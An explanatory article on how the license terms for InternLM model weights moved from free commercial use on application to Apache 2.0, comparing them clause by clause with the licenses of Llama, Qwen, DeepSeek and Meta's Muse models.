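# InternLM licensing: from free commercial use on application to Apache 2.0

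## What does a license on model weights decide?

InternLM is a series of multilingual language models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. The laboratory's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Intern Large Models*, lists the series with related families for images and science. Anyone can download the models, run them on their own machines and train them further, but the terms on which companies may lawfully use them have changed. For earlier models, the laboratory asked companies to apply for a free commercial license. It dropped that step with InternLM3, which the InternLM project dates to 15 January 2025.

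A license is permission from whoever holds rights in a work. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the license determines whether they may build a product on it, alter it, pass it on, or sell it, and under what name. Some developers use standard licenses that lawyers have known for decades, while others write their own.

### Code and weights

A language model consists of code and weights. Programmers write the code, which specifies the model's architecture (which arithmetic operations run, and in what order) and how to run it. The weights are the numbers used in those operations. A training run, rather than a programmer, sets their values, adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. The resulting file is very large; InternLM2.5-20B-Chat has about 20 billion weights. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard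 definition of open source software, describes weights as the learned parameters that overlay an architecture to produce an output from a given input.

A company needs both the code and the weights, but only the code is easy to replace. The model card for InternLM2.5-20B-Chat (the page that describes the model and states its license) has instructions for running the weights with several programs, including vLLM and llama.cpp, which other groups wrote. A company that disliked the terms on the laboratory's own code could switch to one of those. To replace the weights, it would have to pay for its own training run. So when the code and weights have different terms, the terms on the weights usually determine what the company can do.

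Code and weights can have different terms because a license covers only what its owner applies it to. Apache 2.0 applies to a "Work" that a copyright notice marks as falling under it, and a laboratory can put one notice on its code and another on its weights. InternLM did this with InternLM2.5-20B-Chat, whose code is under Apache 2.0 and whose weights are open for academic research and free for commercial use, with an application form for the commercial license. The model card gives these terms in two sentences, and a reader who stopped at "Apache-2.0" would get the terms for the weights wrong. For a version of InternLM3-8B-Instruct, InternLM puts both code and weights under Apache 2.0 in a single line.

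(Whether copyright covers weights at all is an open legal question, and a good deal hangs on it. What follows takes the licenses at their word.)

### Apache 2.0, clause by clause

The Apache License 2.0 was written for software and dates from January 2004. It is permissive, so anyone may use, modify and resell the work for any purpose, with few conditions beyond keeping notices. The full text is in *Apache License 2.0*, an entry in SPDX's catalogue of licenses and their standard short names.

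In Section 2, the copyright grant, each contributor (the licensor and anyone whose work the licensor has taken in) permits everyone to copy the work, make derivative works from it, display it, sublicense it and distribute it. The permission is worldwide, free of charge, perpetual and irrevocable. Because it is irrevocable, people who hold a copy of InternLM3 under Apache 2.0 and follow its conditions would keep their permission and could go on sharing the copy even if Shanghai AI Laboratory deleted the files or released its next model under different terms. The grant is also non-exclusive, so the laboratory can still offer the same weights on other terms, for example to a customer who wants a warranty. Section 2 does not restrict permission by purpose or company size, so a business does not need to ask first.

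A supplier that grants only copyright permission could still sue users over a patent on a technique in the model. Section 3 of Apache 2.0 addresses this by having each contributor license any of its patent claims that its contribution necessarily infringes, either alone or in combination with the work it was added to. The grant does not cover patents held by outsiders.

The patent license ends only if the licensee sues someone, even by counterclaim, alleging that the work itself infringes a patent. The licensee then loses its patent licenses for that work on the day it files. Suppose a firm builds a product on InternLM3 and then sues a rival for running InternLM3, claiming that the model infringes the firm's patent. From that day the firm has no patent license from the laboratory for InternLM3. It keeps its copyright license, because section 3 ends only patent licenses. The firm could not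 avoid this by having a sister company sue, because the license counts all companies under common control as one licensee.

Section 4 sets the conditions for passing copies on. The distributor must:

- give every recipient a copy of the license;
- put prominent notices on any files it has changed;
- keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices;
- reproduce the attributions in the NOTICE file, if the work came with one.

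A company that runs the model on its own servers and sells only the answers doesn't distribute copies, so Apache 2.0 requires almost nothing of it. A company that fine-tunes the weights (trains them further on its own data) and publishes the result has to meet the license's conditions, but it may put its own terms on the modified version, including much stricter ones. The duty to mark changed files is hard to apply to weights. A programmer can put a comment at the top of a source file saying who changed it, but a file of several billion numbers has no obvious place for a notice that a person would read. A line in the model card is the natural substitute, though the license dates from 2004 and gives no guidance on this.

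The remaining clauses protect the licensor. Section 6 lets a user state that a product derives from InternLM but grants no general right to the name. Sections 7 and 8 provide the work "as is" and exclude liability for damages, except where the law or a written agreement requires otherwise. Section 7 also disclaims any warranty of non-infringement, which is probably the warranty that a company's lawyers will worry about with a language model. If somebody claims that the training text contained their work and that the model infringes their rights, the user has no warranty from the laboratory to rely on.

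The other common permissive license, reproduced in SPDX's *MIT License*, gives much the same freedom and requires only that copies keep the copyright and permission notice. It does not expressly grant patent rights or require changed files to be marked.

### What custom licenses add

A custom license is one that a developer writes for its own models. It can borrow text from an existing license. The license for Tencent's Hunyuan models, which is in ScanCode LicenseDB's collection of license texts, uses almost the same words as Apache 2.0 to let users put their own terms on their modifications, but inserts an exception for Tencent's own conditions. Most such additions are of four kinds. The sample clauses here are invented.

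- Prior approval makes some use, typically commercial use, depend on the developer's consent: "Companies must apply to us and receive a license before using the weights in a product."
- A user threshold obliges companies above a set size to obtain a separate license: "Any company with more than 50 million monthly users must negotiate terms with us."
- A use restriction forbids named purposes: "You may not use the model for covert surveillance."
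- Duties on derived models bind whoever builds on the weights and passes the result on, through rules on naming, attribution or keeping the same restrictions: "Any model trained from Heron must have Heron in its name and carry these terms."

Under prior approval, a company has no commercial permission until the developer replies, even if the license is free. The developer also learns who its commercial users are, which none of the other conditions achieves by itself. InternLM's earlier terms for its weights, called the application terms here, required prior approval. A user threshold affects only a few very large firms. A use restriction applies to everyone, including hobbyists, and each user has to judge whether a given project falls under it.

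A license's requirements for derived models determine how far its other terms extend. Without them, a use restriction might no longer apply once someone published a modified copy under looser terms. Some of these requirements are mild. Tencent requires a notice file with copies given to third parties, much as Apache 2.0 requires a copy of its own text. Requiring people to pass on use restrictions is more demanding, and Apache 2.0 doesn't do this because it doesn't restrict what the work is used for.

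### Why an open-weight model may not be open source

The best-known standard for open source AI is stricter than the usage of many developers, who often call any downloadable model open source. The board of the Open Source Initiative approved version 1.0 of this standard, the Open Source AI Definition, in October 2024. It requires four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. InternLM put its application terms for InternLM2.5-20B-Chat under the heading "Open Source License", but requiring an application violates the first freedom. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) also rejects limits based on user numbers, and a ban on named purposes plainly conflicts with use "for any purpose". The definition does allow a license to require that modified versions stay under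 the same terms as the original.

Open source software must have suitable license terms and also come with its source code, because source code is the form in which a programmer would choose to modify a program. For a trained model, the Open Source Initiative settled on a combination of data information, code and parameters as the equivalent of source code.

The data information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must fully describe all the training data, including where it came from and how it was selected, labeled and filtered. The developer must also list the publicly available data and the data that others can obtain from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get each. InternLM's report that it trained InternLM3 on 4 trillion tokens (pieces of words) would fall far short of these requirements by itself.

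The developer may withhold data that it cannot share, such as medical records, if it describes that data. The Open Source Initiative's documents differ slightly on data that the developer can share. The definition calls for descriptions and lists, while *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a page of answers to common questions, also requires developers to share "open training data", which anyone may copy, modify and reshare.

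The definition requires the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under licenses the organization has approved. The weights and other parameters need approved "terms". The drafters chose that word over "license" to avoid implying that a license is the only legal mechanism for keeping weights free. They still want an explicit assurance, alongside the weights, that everyone may use them freely.

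The definition requires the same data information and code for "open source weights" as for a whole system, so a developer cannot meet it by releasing the weights alone under that name. Apache 2.0, however, lets people distribute a work in source form or in any form mechanically derived from it, so a laboratory can publish weights under that license without releasing its training code or describing its data.

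The European Open Source AI Index's *Intern-S1* (2026) lists Intern-S1-Pro, a later model from the same laboratory, as having an Apache 2.0 license and available weights, but found no training code and no information on data sources. For other models, the obstacle is the legal terms. When volunteers tested the Open Source Initiative's definition on existing systems, they judged that BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass if their developers changed those terms. Pythia, OLMo and T5 were among those that passed. The Initiative stresses that these results are not certifications.

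Many people in the open source world dislike the definition. The main complaints in FOSS Force (2025) are that it does not require open training data, that the term "open source" should perhaps not apply to AI at all, and that stretching the term could make it meaningless. The Open Source Initiative replies to the first complaint that requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, and would exclude fields such as medicine. It also argues that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the training data.

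This second argument also seems to count against requiring a description of the data, since someone can fine-tune InternLM3 without one, using the weights and publicly available tools. The definition's extra requirements make more sense for someone who wants to rebuild a model from scratch, as in the organization's example of leaving out the nonpublic data.

In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, from August 2026, Mark Surman presents a framework that treats openness as a gradient and assesses data, code, weights and documentation separately. The year before, Stefano Maffulli, then executive director of the Open Source Initiative, had instead defended a single threshold that a system either meets or doesn't. A legislator who wants to exempt open source AI from a rule, as the EU did in its AI Act, needs something like Maffulli's threshold. The gradient is more useful to a company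 deciding whether it can ship a product on InternLM3, because permissive terms on the weights settle that question even if the training data stay secret.

The threshold set by the Open Source AI Definition may change. An All Things Open conference session, *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), promised news of recommendations to the Open Source Initiative's board for an updated version. The Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced meetings in Raleigh and Barcelona in October 2026 to discuss the definition's future. No successor has appeared so far; the website menu on the Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026), a post dated 1 December, still lists version 1.0.

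## What were InternLM's terms, and when did they change?

The InternLM team publishes each model in its own repository on Hugging Face and keeps the project's code on GitHub. Both sites record every change to a repository as a commit, which includes the date, the username of the person who made it, and the lines added or deleted. These commits show the exact day of most changes to InternLM's licenses.

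### July to September 2023

InternLM-7B, the base model of the first generation, was first uploaded on 6 July 2023, according to its commit history (InternLM, 2023). The team edited the model card several times over the next eight days, but no commit title mentions a license until 14 August. That day, the contributor x54-729 made two commits. The first was titled "Add LICENSE and change pipeline tag". The second, *Update License*, deleted one line from the top of the model card, the license tag apache-2.0 (x54-729, 2023).

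Until then, anyone who filtered Hugging Face's models by license would have found InternLM-7B among the Apache ones. It is unclear how long the model had carried the Apache tag. The tag may date from July, or x54-729 may have added it in the first commit that day and removed it in the second.

On 4 September, InternLM's commit *Update LICENSE in README* added the application terms to the model card in English and Chinese. The words "application form" did not yet link to a form. A second commit of the same name and date, by x54-729, linked them to two questionnaires on a Tencent survey site, one in each language, and put the word "free" in bold.

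The new passage replaced an older one whose wording is unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether a company needed permission in July and August 2023. A firm that downloaded InternLM-7B while the apache-2.0 tag was up could argue that it has been free to use the weights ever since, because permission under Apache 2.0 is irrevocable. That argument seems too weak to build a product on, because the repository held both code and weights, the tag did not distinguish between them, and the older passage may have set separate terms for the weights.

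### How the application worked

Companies could get a commercial license for free, but they had to apply for it. In the English text, the weights are "fully open for academic research" and "also allow free commercial usage", and a second sentence invites readers to fill in the form "to apply for a commercial license". The first sentence alone could be read as already giving companies permission. The Chinese text is clearer because it puts the free license and the application in one clause, which translates roughly as "one may also apply for a free license for commercial use".

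Any company that wanted to use the weights commercially, whatever its size, therefore had to apply, while academic researchers did not. The text is unclear about hobbyists, who are neither academic nor commercial, and about whether a company that only wants to test a model before deciding on it is doing research. The card also has no criteria for approval, no deadline for a reply, and no copy of the license that successful applicants would receive. A company therefore could not tell in advance whether that license would cover fine-tuned versions, the next InternLM model, or a buyer of the company.

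The application gave a company legal permission to use the models commercially, but nobody needed that permission to download them. The cards for these models include a few lines of code that download and load the weights with no approval step.

At least one applicant had to wait for a reply. The team released InternLM-20B on 20 September 2023. About a week after sending in the form, KnutJaegersberg asked how long a reply would take in *commercial license*, a discussion on that model's page. The team answered that China's National Day holiday, from 29 September to 6 October, had caused delays, and asked for nearly one more week. KnutJaegersberg later wrote, "Have not yet received an answer."

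The discussion does not record the outcome. The holiday is a reasonable excuse for the delay, and little can be inferred from one applicant's experience about how the team treated the rest. But the approval requirement delayed even an enthusiastic user by some weeks. The applicant had applied within about ten days of the release, praised the model, and suggested a version compatible with the tools built for Llama, Meta's series of models, to help it spread.

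### The same terms through 2024

The second generation, InternLM2, came out on 17 January 2024. The next day a contributor updated the license text on the card for InternLM2-Base-20B. InternLM tagged the model's license as "other", which Hugging Face uses for licenses outside its standard list. This was more accurate than the Apache tag on InternLM-7B, since commercial use of the weights required an application.

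The InternLM2.5 7B models appeared on 3 July 2024, and the 1.8B and 20B models followed at the start of August (the project's news list has 1 August and its table of models has 5 August). In November 2024 the license section on the project's main GitHub page still had the application terms, and it covered everything listed there, from the first InternLM2 models to the InternLM2.5 series. The wording did not change from September 2023 to the end of 2024, and the links went to the same two questionnaires.

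### The change in January 2025

InternLM3 also began with the old terms. haijunlv, a member of the InternLM organization on Hugging Face, wrote the first full card for InternLM3-8B-Instruct. The card, added in *Upload README.md*, included the application terms word for word, with both questionnaire links. haijunlv proposed it on 14 January 2025 and merged it on 15 January, the model's official release date. The card also cited the technical report for InternLM2, so haijunlv may have started from an older card and carried the license section over.

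After the next change, a small update to the card, InternLM's file list still showed no license file. haijunlv added one in a further update, *update readme*, also proposed and merged on 15 January. That update added 396 lines and deleted 21. The file, LICENSE.txt, is 11.4 kilobytes, about the size of the full Apache 2.0 text, and InternLM tagged the page apache-2.0. The team uploaded new weight files around the same time, so a company that downloaded the model in the first hours should download it again.

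The sentence in the card changed in that update or soon afterwards. By March 2025, InternLM had licensed the code and weights of a compressed version of InternLM3-8B-Instruct under Apache 2.0 in both the English and Chinese text. The Chinese sentence is slightly narrower than the English because it refers to the code and weights of "this repository".

The application terms therefore formally applied to InternLM3 for about a day. This no longer matters, because anyone can use the same model under the later Apache license.

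haijunlv left the description blank on both the first card and the update that added the license file, and the team appears to have given no reason elsewhere. Other Chinese developers made the same move in 2025. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, part of their newsletter on open models, credit it largely to DeepSeek, which gave up its custom license when it released its R1 model under MIT. That explanation does not fit InternLM3, which came out five days before R1. It may fit the laboratory's later models.

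### Which terms apply to which model

Since InternLM3, Shanghai AI Laboratory has released most of its large models under other names, and their licenses are surprisingly hard to determine. Intern-S1 is a model for scientific work that handles images as well as text. InternLM's page for the smaller version, *Intern-S1-mini*, has the tag apache-2.0. Ecosyste.ms, a service that catalogues open source projects, lists the GitHub project for the full-size Intern-S1 as Apache 2.0.

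A license label on a GitHub project is weaker evidence than a tag on the weights. In May 2024 Ecosyste.ms listed the main InternLM project as Apache 2.0 too, but that license then covered only the code. Intern-S1's weights are probably under Apache 2.0, given the tag on the smaller version, but a company should check the model's own page before relying on that.

The laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, with about a trillion weights, on 4 February 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). The text of InternLM's *Intern-S1-Pro* card has no license section. That leaves the European Open Source AI Index's Apache 2.0 listing as evidence of the license, but the same entry was carelessly filled in, since it dates the model's release to March 2024, almost two years too early.

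vLLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, a guide to running that model from the next series, describes it as Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with further training by the laboratory. A company that uses it needs permission for Alibaba's part as well as the laboratory's, because the laboratory cannot pass on more rights in Qwen3.5 than it received. The larger model's card, InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview-397B*, had no license section in its text in August 2026. In September, Shanghai AI Laboratory also listed Intern-S2-397B, Intern-S2-Mobius and Atria-Dawn-Preview on its Hugging Face page, but the list does not include licenses.

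| Model | Released | Terms for the weights | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-7B and its chat version | July 2023 | Application terms | Chat version's card, July 2026 |
| InternLM-20B | September 2023 | Application terms | An applicant's use of the form, autumn 2023 |
| InternLM2 | From January 2024 | Application terms | Card for InternLM2-Base-20B, July 2026 |
| InternLM2.5 | July and August 2024 | Application terms on the safer reading; see below | Card for InternLM2.5-20B-Chat, July 2026 |
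| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 15 January 2025 | Apache 2.0 | License file and tag, plus the card for a compressed version |
| Intern-S1 | July 2025 | Probably Apache 2.0 | Label on the GitHub project |
| Intern-S1-mini | 2025 | Apache 2.0 | License tag |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 4 February 2026 | Probably Apache 2.0 | European Open Source AI Index |
| Intern-S2-Preview | 2026 | Unconfirmed; Qwen3.5's license also matters | vLLM's guide, for the link to Qwen3.5 |
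| Intern-S2-Preview-397B, Intern-S2-397B, Intern-S2-Mobius, Atria-Dawn-Preview | 2026 | Unconfirmed; check the tag and license file on each page | None |

In July 2026, the card for InternLM's first chat model still listed the application terms, and the model had 32,867 downloads in the previous month. The card for InternLM2-Base-20B listed the same terms and showed 15,968 downloads.

### The conflict over InternLM2.5-20B-Chat

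InternLM has published conflicting license terms for InternLM2.5-20B-Chat. In July 2026, a year and a half after InternLM3, the model's card still listed the application terms. InternLM also offers a 4-bit version, which needs far less memory because it stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. That version's 31-byte card contains only the tag apache-2.0.

A company can argue from the 4-bit version's license that the full model is also under Apache 2.0. The two versions differ only in how precisely they store their weights, and it would be odd for the team to let anyone sell a product built on one but require an application for the other. The laboratory later used Apache 2.0 for InternLM3 too.

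The case for following the card is stronger, though, because it states terms for these particular weights, while the tag is on a different set of files. In November 2024 the application terms on the project's main GitHub page also covered the whole InternLM2.5 series. The team changed the InternLM3 card to Apache 2.0 within about a day of merging the first version, but in eighteen months it has not done the same for InternLM2.5-20B-Chat. That may be an oversight, but a company cannot tell from the page whether it was deliberate.

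It is harder to say whether the Apache tag on the 4-bit version is reliable. The team that made the original model put the tag on those exact files. The laboratory is free to license a compressed copy more generously than the original, and a court might be reluctant to let it sue someone who had relied on its label. But the text of the model card doesn't confirm the tag, and the team has put an Apache tag on a model and then removed it before, with InternLM-7B in August 2023.

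A careful company should treat InternLM2.5-20B-Chat as covered by the application terms until the laboratory confirms otherwise in writing. It can write to the contact address on the card to ask whether Apache 2.0 now covers this model, and request a reply that names the model and version. It can fill in the form at the same time. The license is free, so the main drawback is the wait, and KnutJaegersberg's experience is a reason not to schedule a product launch around a quick answer. The company should also keep a dated copy of the card and any license file, because the team can edit both at any time.

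A company that can't wait could use InternLM3-8B-Instruct instead. It has fewer than half as many weights as InternLM2.5-20B-Chat but, by the team's own figures, scores slightly higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge (76.6 against 73.5). The comparison is rough, because the older model was given five worked examples before each question and the newer one was given none. Switching is harder for a company that has already fine-tuned the 20B model, because it would have to repeat that training on the new weights.

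## How do InternLM's terms compare with those of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek?

In 2023, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models all had custom terms, some stricter than InternLM's and some looser. Qwen and DeepSeek have since moved to permissive licenses for many of their models, as InternLM did, while Meta has moved only partway toward permissive licensing.

### Llama's user threshold

Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023 for research only, and SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* lists its commercial use as not allowed. Meta loosened its terms on 18 July 2023 with Llama 2, which most companies could use in a product without asking permission. Seven weeks later, InternLM added terms to the InternLM-7B card that offered a free commercial license on application. These were more generous on commercial use than the first Llama's terms, but they required an application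 that most companies didn't need for Llama 2.

The exception in the Llama 2 license is for companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release. They need a separate license from Meta. That month was June 2023, according to Fortune (2023), which described the clause as a move to lock out rivals. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* still has the same figure.

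Meta counts users only once for each version, so a company that passes the limit later keeps its rights to that version. A company with 600 million users in June 2023 and 800 million a year later would have kept its rights to Llama 2, but it would have to count again for the next version. For Llama 3.2, released on 25 September 2024, the count was for August. It covers everything the company offers, whether or not Llama is part of it. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* includes customers for software applications and hardware devices.

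A company above the threshold is in a worse position than an applicant to InternLM was. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) gives it no rights, even for research, until Meta grants a license "in its sole discretion", whereas InternLM's terms withheld only commercial use. The threshold does not apply to a company that receives Llama as part of someone else's finished product.

### Llama's other conditions

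The Llama 2 license also forbids using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", apart from Llama 2 itself and models derived from it. Developers often train a model on text written by a stronger one, but under this license they could not, for instance, use Llama 2 to write practice questions for training InternLM. Meta kept the restriction for Llama 3 and lifted it with Llama 3.1, though a developer who releases a model trained this way must begin its name with "Llama".

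That naming condition also covers models that contain no Llama weights. In Meta's example, a developer who trains a new model partly on text generated by Llama 3.1 has to begin the model's name with "Llama". Even prominent developers don't seem to comply consistently. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training a Llama model further, but the name includes "Llama" without beginning with it.

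Anyone who offers a product or service containing Llama 3.2 must also supply a copy of the license and prominently display "Built with Llama". For Llama 3, the label was "Built with Meta Llama 3", according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas. Meta would consider the label prominent in the first few sentences of an "about" page, but not on the last page of a four-page article. These requirements apply even to a company that keeps the model on its own servers, unlike the conditions of Apache 2.0.

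Each Llama license includes an acceptable use policy. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits spam, fake reviews and passing off the model's output as a person's work, among other things. Meta also bars everyone from using Llama to operate critical infrastructure. In its example, an electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid but could use it for unrelated work.

Since Llama 3.2, the policy has withheld rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Because the restriction depends on where the licensee is based, a company based outside the EU may sell a product containing these models to European customers, and developers in its European office may work on it. A French company may not build the same product, although it can use one built by a competitor based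 outside the EU.

The Llama license is also easier to lose than Apache 2.0. Meta may end it if the licensee breaches any term, and the licensee must then delete the model. A licensee who sues claiming that Llama or its output infringes their intellectual property loses the whole license upon filing, whereas one who files a patent suit under Apache 2.0 loses only the patent license. The Llama licensee must also indemnify Meta against third-party claims over the licensee's use of the model.

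### What Meta releases now

Meta's newer models are called Muse. It released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, on 10 August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The license is Apache 2.0 (Meta, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, 2026), so a company can use Glimmer on the same terms as InternLM3. But Meta did not release the weights of Muse Wonder, which it launched in October. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, as saying that the company will "generally not open-source our most powerful models".

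Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights, comes in between. Meta released it on 15 October 2026 under a new custom license, the Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says only that "many developers" can use the model for free, and published accounts differ on who has to pay.

Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that a company needs a separate agreement if it sells Muse Spark Open as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Developers who adapt the model or ship it inside their own software pay nothing. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, puts the limit at $20 million a month across the entire business of a company deploying the model. Lambert's limit is twelve times as high but seems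 to apply to more kinds of business. A cautious company would assume the lower figure and the wider scope until it has read the license.

The rest of the license resembles Llama's. Products must show a label, and Riley reports that the license prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses. Lambert says the conditions also cover the model's outputs, which leaves it unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on them. Copies come with the same terms. For example, Unsloth's converted version of the weights, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, is tagged muse-model-license.

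Lambert doubts that this will matter much in practice, because almost nobody complied with earlier labeling rules, many users will probably ignore the new license, and Meta will probably pursue only egregious violations. He may well be right about small developers, but a company with a hundred million users is much easier to notice, and its lawyers are unlikely to approve a product on the assumption that Meta won't sue.

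### Qwen's move to Apache 2.0

Alibaba's early terms for Qwen combined a user threshold like Meta's with an application form like InternLM's. The Tongyi Qianwen license of August 2023 (Tongyi Qianwen is the Chinese name for Qwen) required permission for commercial use only above 100 million monthly users, a seventh of Meta's threshold. It set no fixed date for counting users, so a company could need permission later if it grew past the threshold. On the project page, Alibaba also asked commercial users to fill in a form, much as InternLM did, even if the license didn't require them to get permission. A few sizes, including Qwen-1.8B and later Qwen2.5-3B, had a research license that excluded commercial use unless the company made a separate arrangement with Alibaba.

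The details of these older Qwen licenses and DeepSeek's first license still need to be checked against the license files. A company that runs one of the models should check its license file anyway, since terms varied by size and version.

Alibaba moved its Qwen models to Apache 2.0 in stages. In June 2024 it put most of Qwen2 under Apache 2.0 but kept a custom license for the largest model, the 72B. It did much the same with Qwen2.5 that September. Qwen3, released on 29 April 2025 in sizes from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, is entirely under Apache 2.0.

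On the Qwen3 project page, Qwen applies Apache 2.0 to "all our open-weight models", which, read literally, would include Qwen2.5-72B. A company using that older model should still follow the license file in that model's repository, because the page is about Qwen3 and its next sentence refers readers to each model's own license file. Likewise, a company using InternLM2.5-20B-Chat should follow that model's card.

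Alibaba sold access to Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, without publishing the weights. Riley counts the more recent Qwen3.8 among China's open models, but its license is unconfirmed.

### DeepSeek and the order of events in January 2025

DeepSeek's first license, from October 2023, let companies of any size sell products built on its models, with no user threshold and no application. Companies had to accept a list of forbidden uses, including any military use, and impose the same restrictions on anyone who received the model or a modified version from them. DeepSeek still used this license for the weights of V3, its strongest model at the end of December 2024.

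InternLM3 had its Apache license file by 15 January 2025, before DeepSeek released R1 under MIT on 20 January, so R1's release cannot have prompted InternLM's change. DeepSeek's best-known model still had a custom license when InternLM switched.

Qwen2.5 is a more plausible influence, at least by date. Its 7B model, close in size to InternLM3-8B-Instruct, had been available under Apache 2.0 for four months. A laboratory that wants companies to adopt its model has an obvious reason to drop an application form that its nearest competitor doesn't require, but it is a guess that this influenced InternLM.

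R1's license let companies use its output to train other models, and DeepSeek expressly invited them to do so. In March 2025 DeepSeek released an updated V3 under the MIT license too. The terms of the smaller R1 models need more careful checking, because DeepSeek made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output, and Meta's conditions still apply to the Llama-based ones.

The license of DeepSeek's newest series, the V4 models, is unconfirmed. MIT would fit DeepSeek's practice since R1, but a license for one model does not cover the next, so a business should check the license file for the exact version it downloads.

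### The conditions side by side

| License | Prior approval | User threshold | Use restriction | Duties on derived models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM application terms | Every commercial user | None | None on the card; the license sent to applicants is unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Apache 2.0 (InternLM3, Qwen3, Muse Glimmer) | None | None | None | Keep notices, mark changed files and include the license in copies |
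| First Llama license | No commercial use | None | Research only | Unconfirmed |
| Llama 2 | Only above the threshold | 700 million a month, counted at release | Use policy; no improving other language models | Include the license and a notice in copies |
| Llama 3 | Only above the threshold | 700 million a month, counted at release | Use policy; no improving other language models | As for Llama 2, plus a label and a naming rule |
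| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Only above the threshold | 700 million a month, counted at release | Use policy; from 3.2, no multimodal rights for EU-based licensees | Label; names begin with "Llama", even for models trained only on outputs |
| Muse Model License | For some companies above a revenue limit | None; the limit is $20 million in revenue, over a year or a month | Use policy; no military or critical infrastructure use | Label; conditions may extend to models trained on outputs |
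| Tongyi Qianwen and Qwen licenses | Only above the threshold, though early project pages had a form | 100 million a month, with no fixed date | Early versions barred improving other language models | Include the license and a notice in copies; later versions add a label |
| Qwen research licenses | Every commercial user | None | Noncommercial use only | Include the license and a notice in copies |
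| DeepSeek's first license | None | None | List of forbidden uses, including military use | Pass the same restrictions on |
| MIT (DeepSeek-R1) | None | None | None | Keep the copyright and permission notice in copies |

### A company with 150 million users

Suppose a company based outside the EU has 150 million monthly users and annual revenue far above $20 million. It fine-tunes a model into a writing assistant and sells subscriptions. The model runs on the company's own servers, so customers never receive the weights.

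With InternLM2.5-20B-Chat, the company should apply to the laboratory and wait for a license before it launches, as a three-person startup would. The company should also ask whether the license covers its fine-tuned version.

The company has more than 100 million users, so it would have to ask Alibaba for a license to use Qwen2.5-72B. It could argue that the threshold counts only users of the product in question, and that a new assistant has none yet. Qwen's wording might allow that argument, but the company would be relying on a generous reading of a clause written for companies of about its size. Meta's clause rules the argument out because it counts users of all products from the company and its affiliates. For Qwen2.5-3B, the company would need a separate commercial license even if it had only ten users, and it could not use the first Llama model at all.

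The company is well below Meta's limit of 700 million monthly active users, so it can use Llama 4 without asking. It has to display "Built with Llama", supply the license, keep customers within the use policy and start the fine-tuned model's name with "Llama". The naming rule covers the model rather than the product, so the company could apparently sell an assistant called Quill that runs on a model called Llama Quill. If the company were based in the EU, it would have no rights to Llama 4's models because they are multimodal.

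Muse Spark Open is the hardest case. According to Riley, the company can build the model into its own software for free but must make a deal with Meta to sell the model as a hosted service. A subscription to a writing assistant on the company's servers could count as either. According to Lambert, the test is whether the whole business takes in more than $20 million a month. The company should get an answer from Meta before it fine-tunes anything.

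It could launch on the original DeepSeek-V3 without anyone's approval, but would need to write DeepSeek's restrictions into its customer terms and turn away military customers.

InternLM3, Qwen3, Muse Glimmer and DeepSeek-R1 are the simplest choices because the company needs no permission and has almost no obligations as long as the model stays on its servers. If the company later offers a version that runs on customers' phones, it will be distributing the weights and will have to meet the Apache or MIT conditions for copies.

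## What difference do license terms make in the dispute over open-weight release?

The company in the last example wants to obey its model's license. But the dispute over whether laboratories should release weights at all is largely about people who would ignore the license, such as fraudsters and hackers, and about governments that distrust the model's maker. License terms do little to restrain either group. They have a clearer effect in the EU, where they help determine a laboratory's legal duties.

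### Should a license forbid misuse?

A Responsible AI License, or RAIL, lets anyone use and modify a model except for a list of harmful purposes, and anyone who passes the model on must include the same restrictions. The research collaboration BigScience released its language model BLOOM under such a license. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) call for more of these licenses. They argue that a model card only informs people, and that a separate use policy has little legal force unless the license incorporates it, because the license often overrides the policy. Alibaba, for example, publishes a usage policy for Qwen but releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which permits every use.

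Chae and colleagues found that about 61% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had permissive licenses, and only 21% had a model card that referred to a use policy. They propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for models, with a use policy attached.

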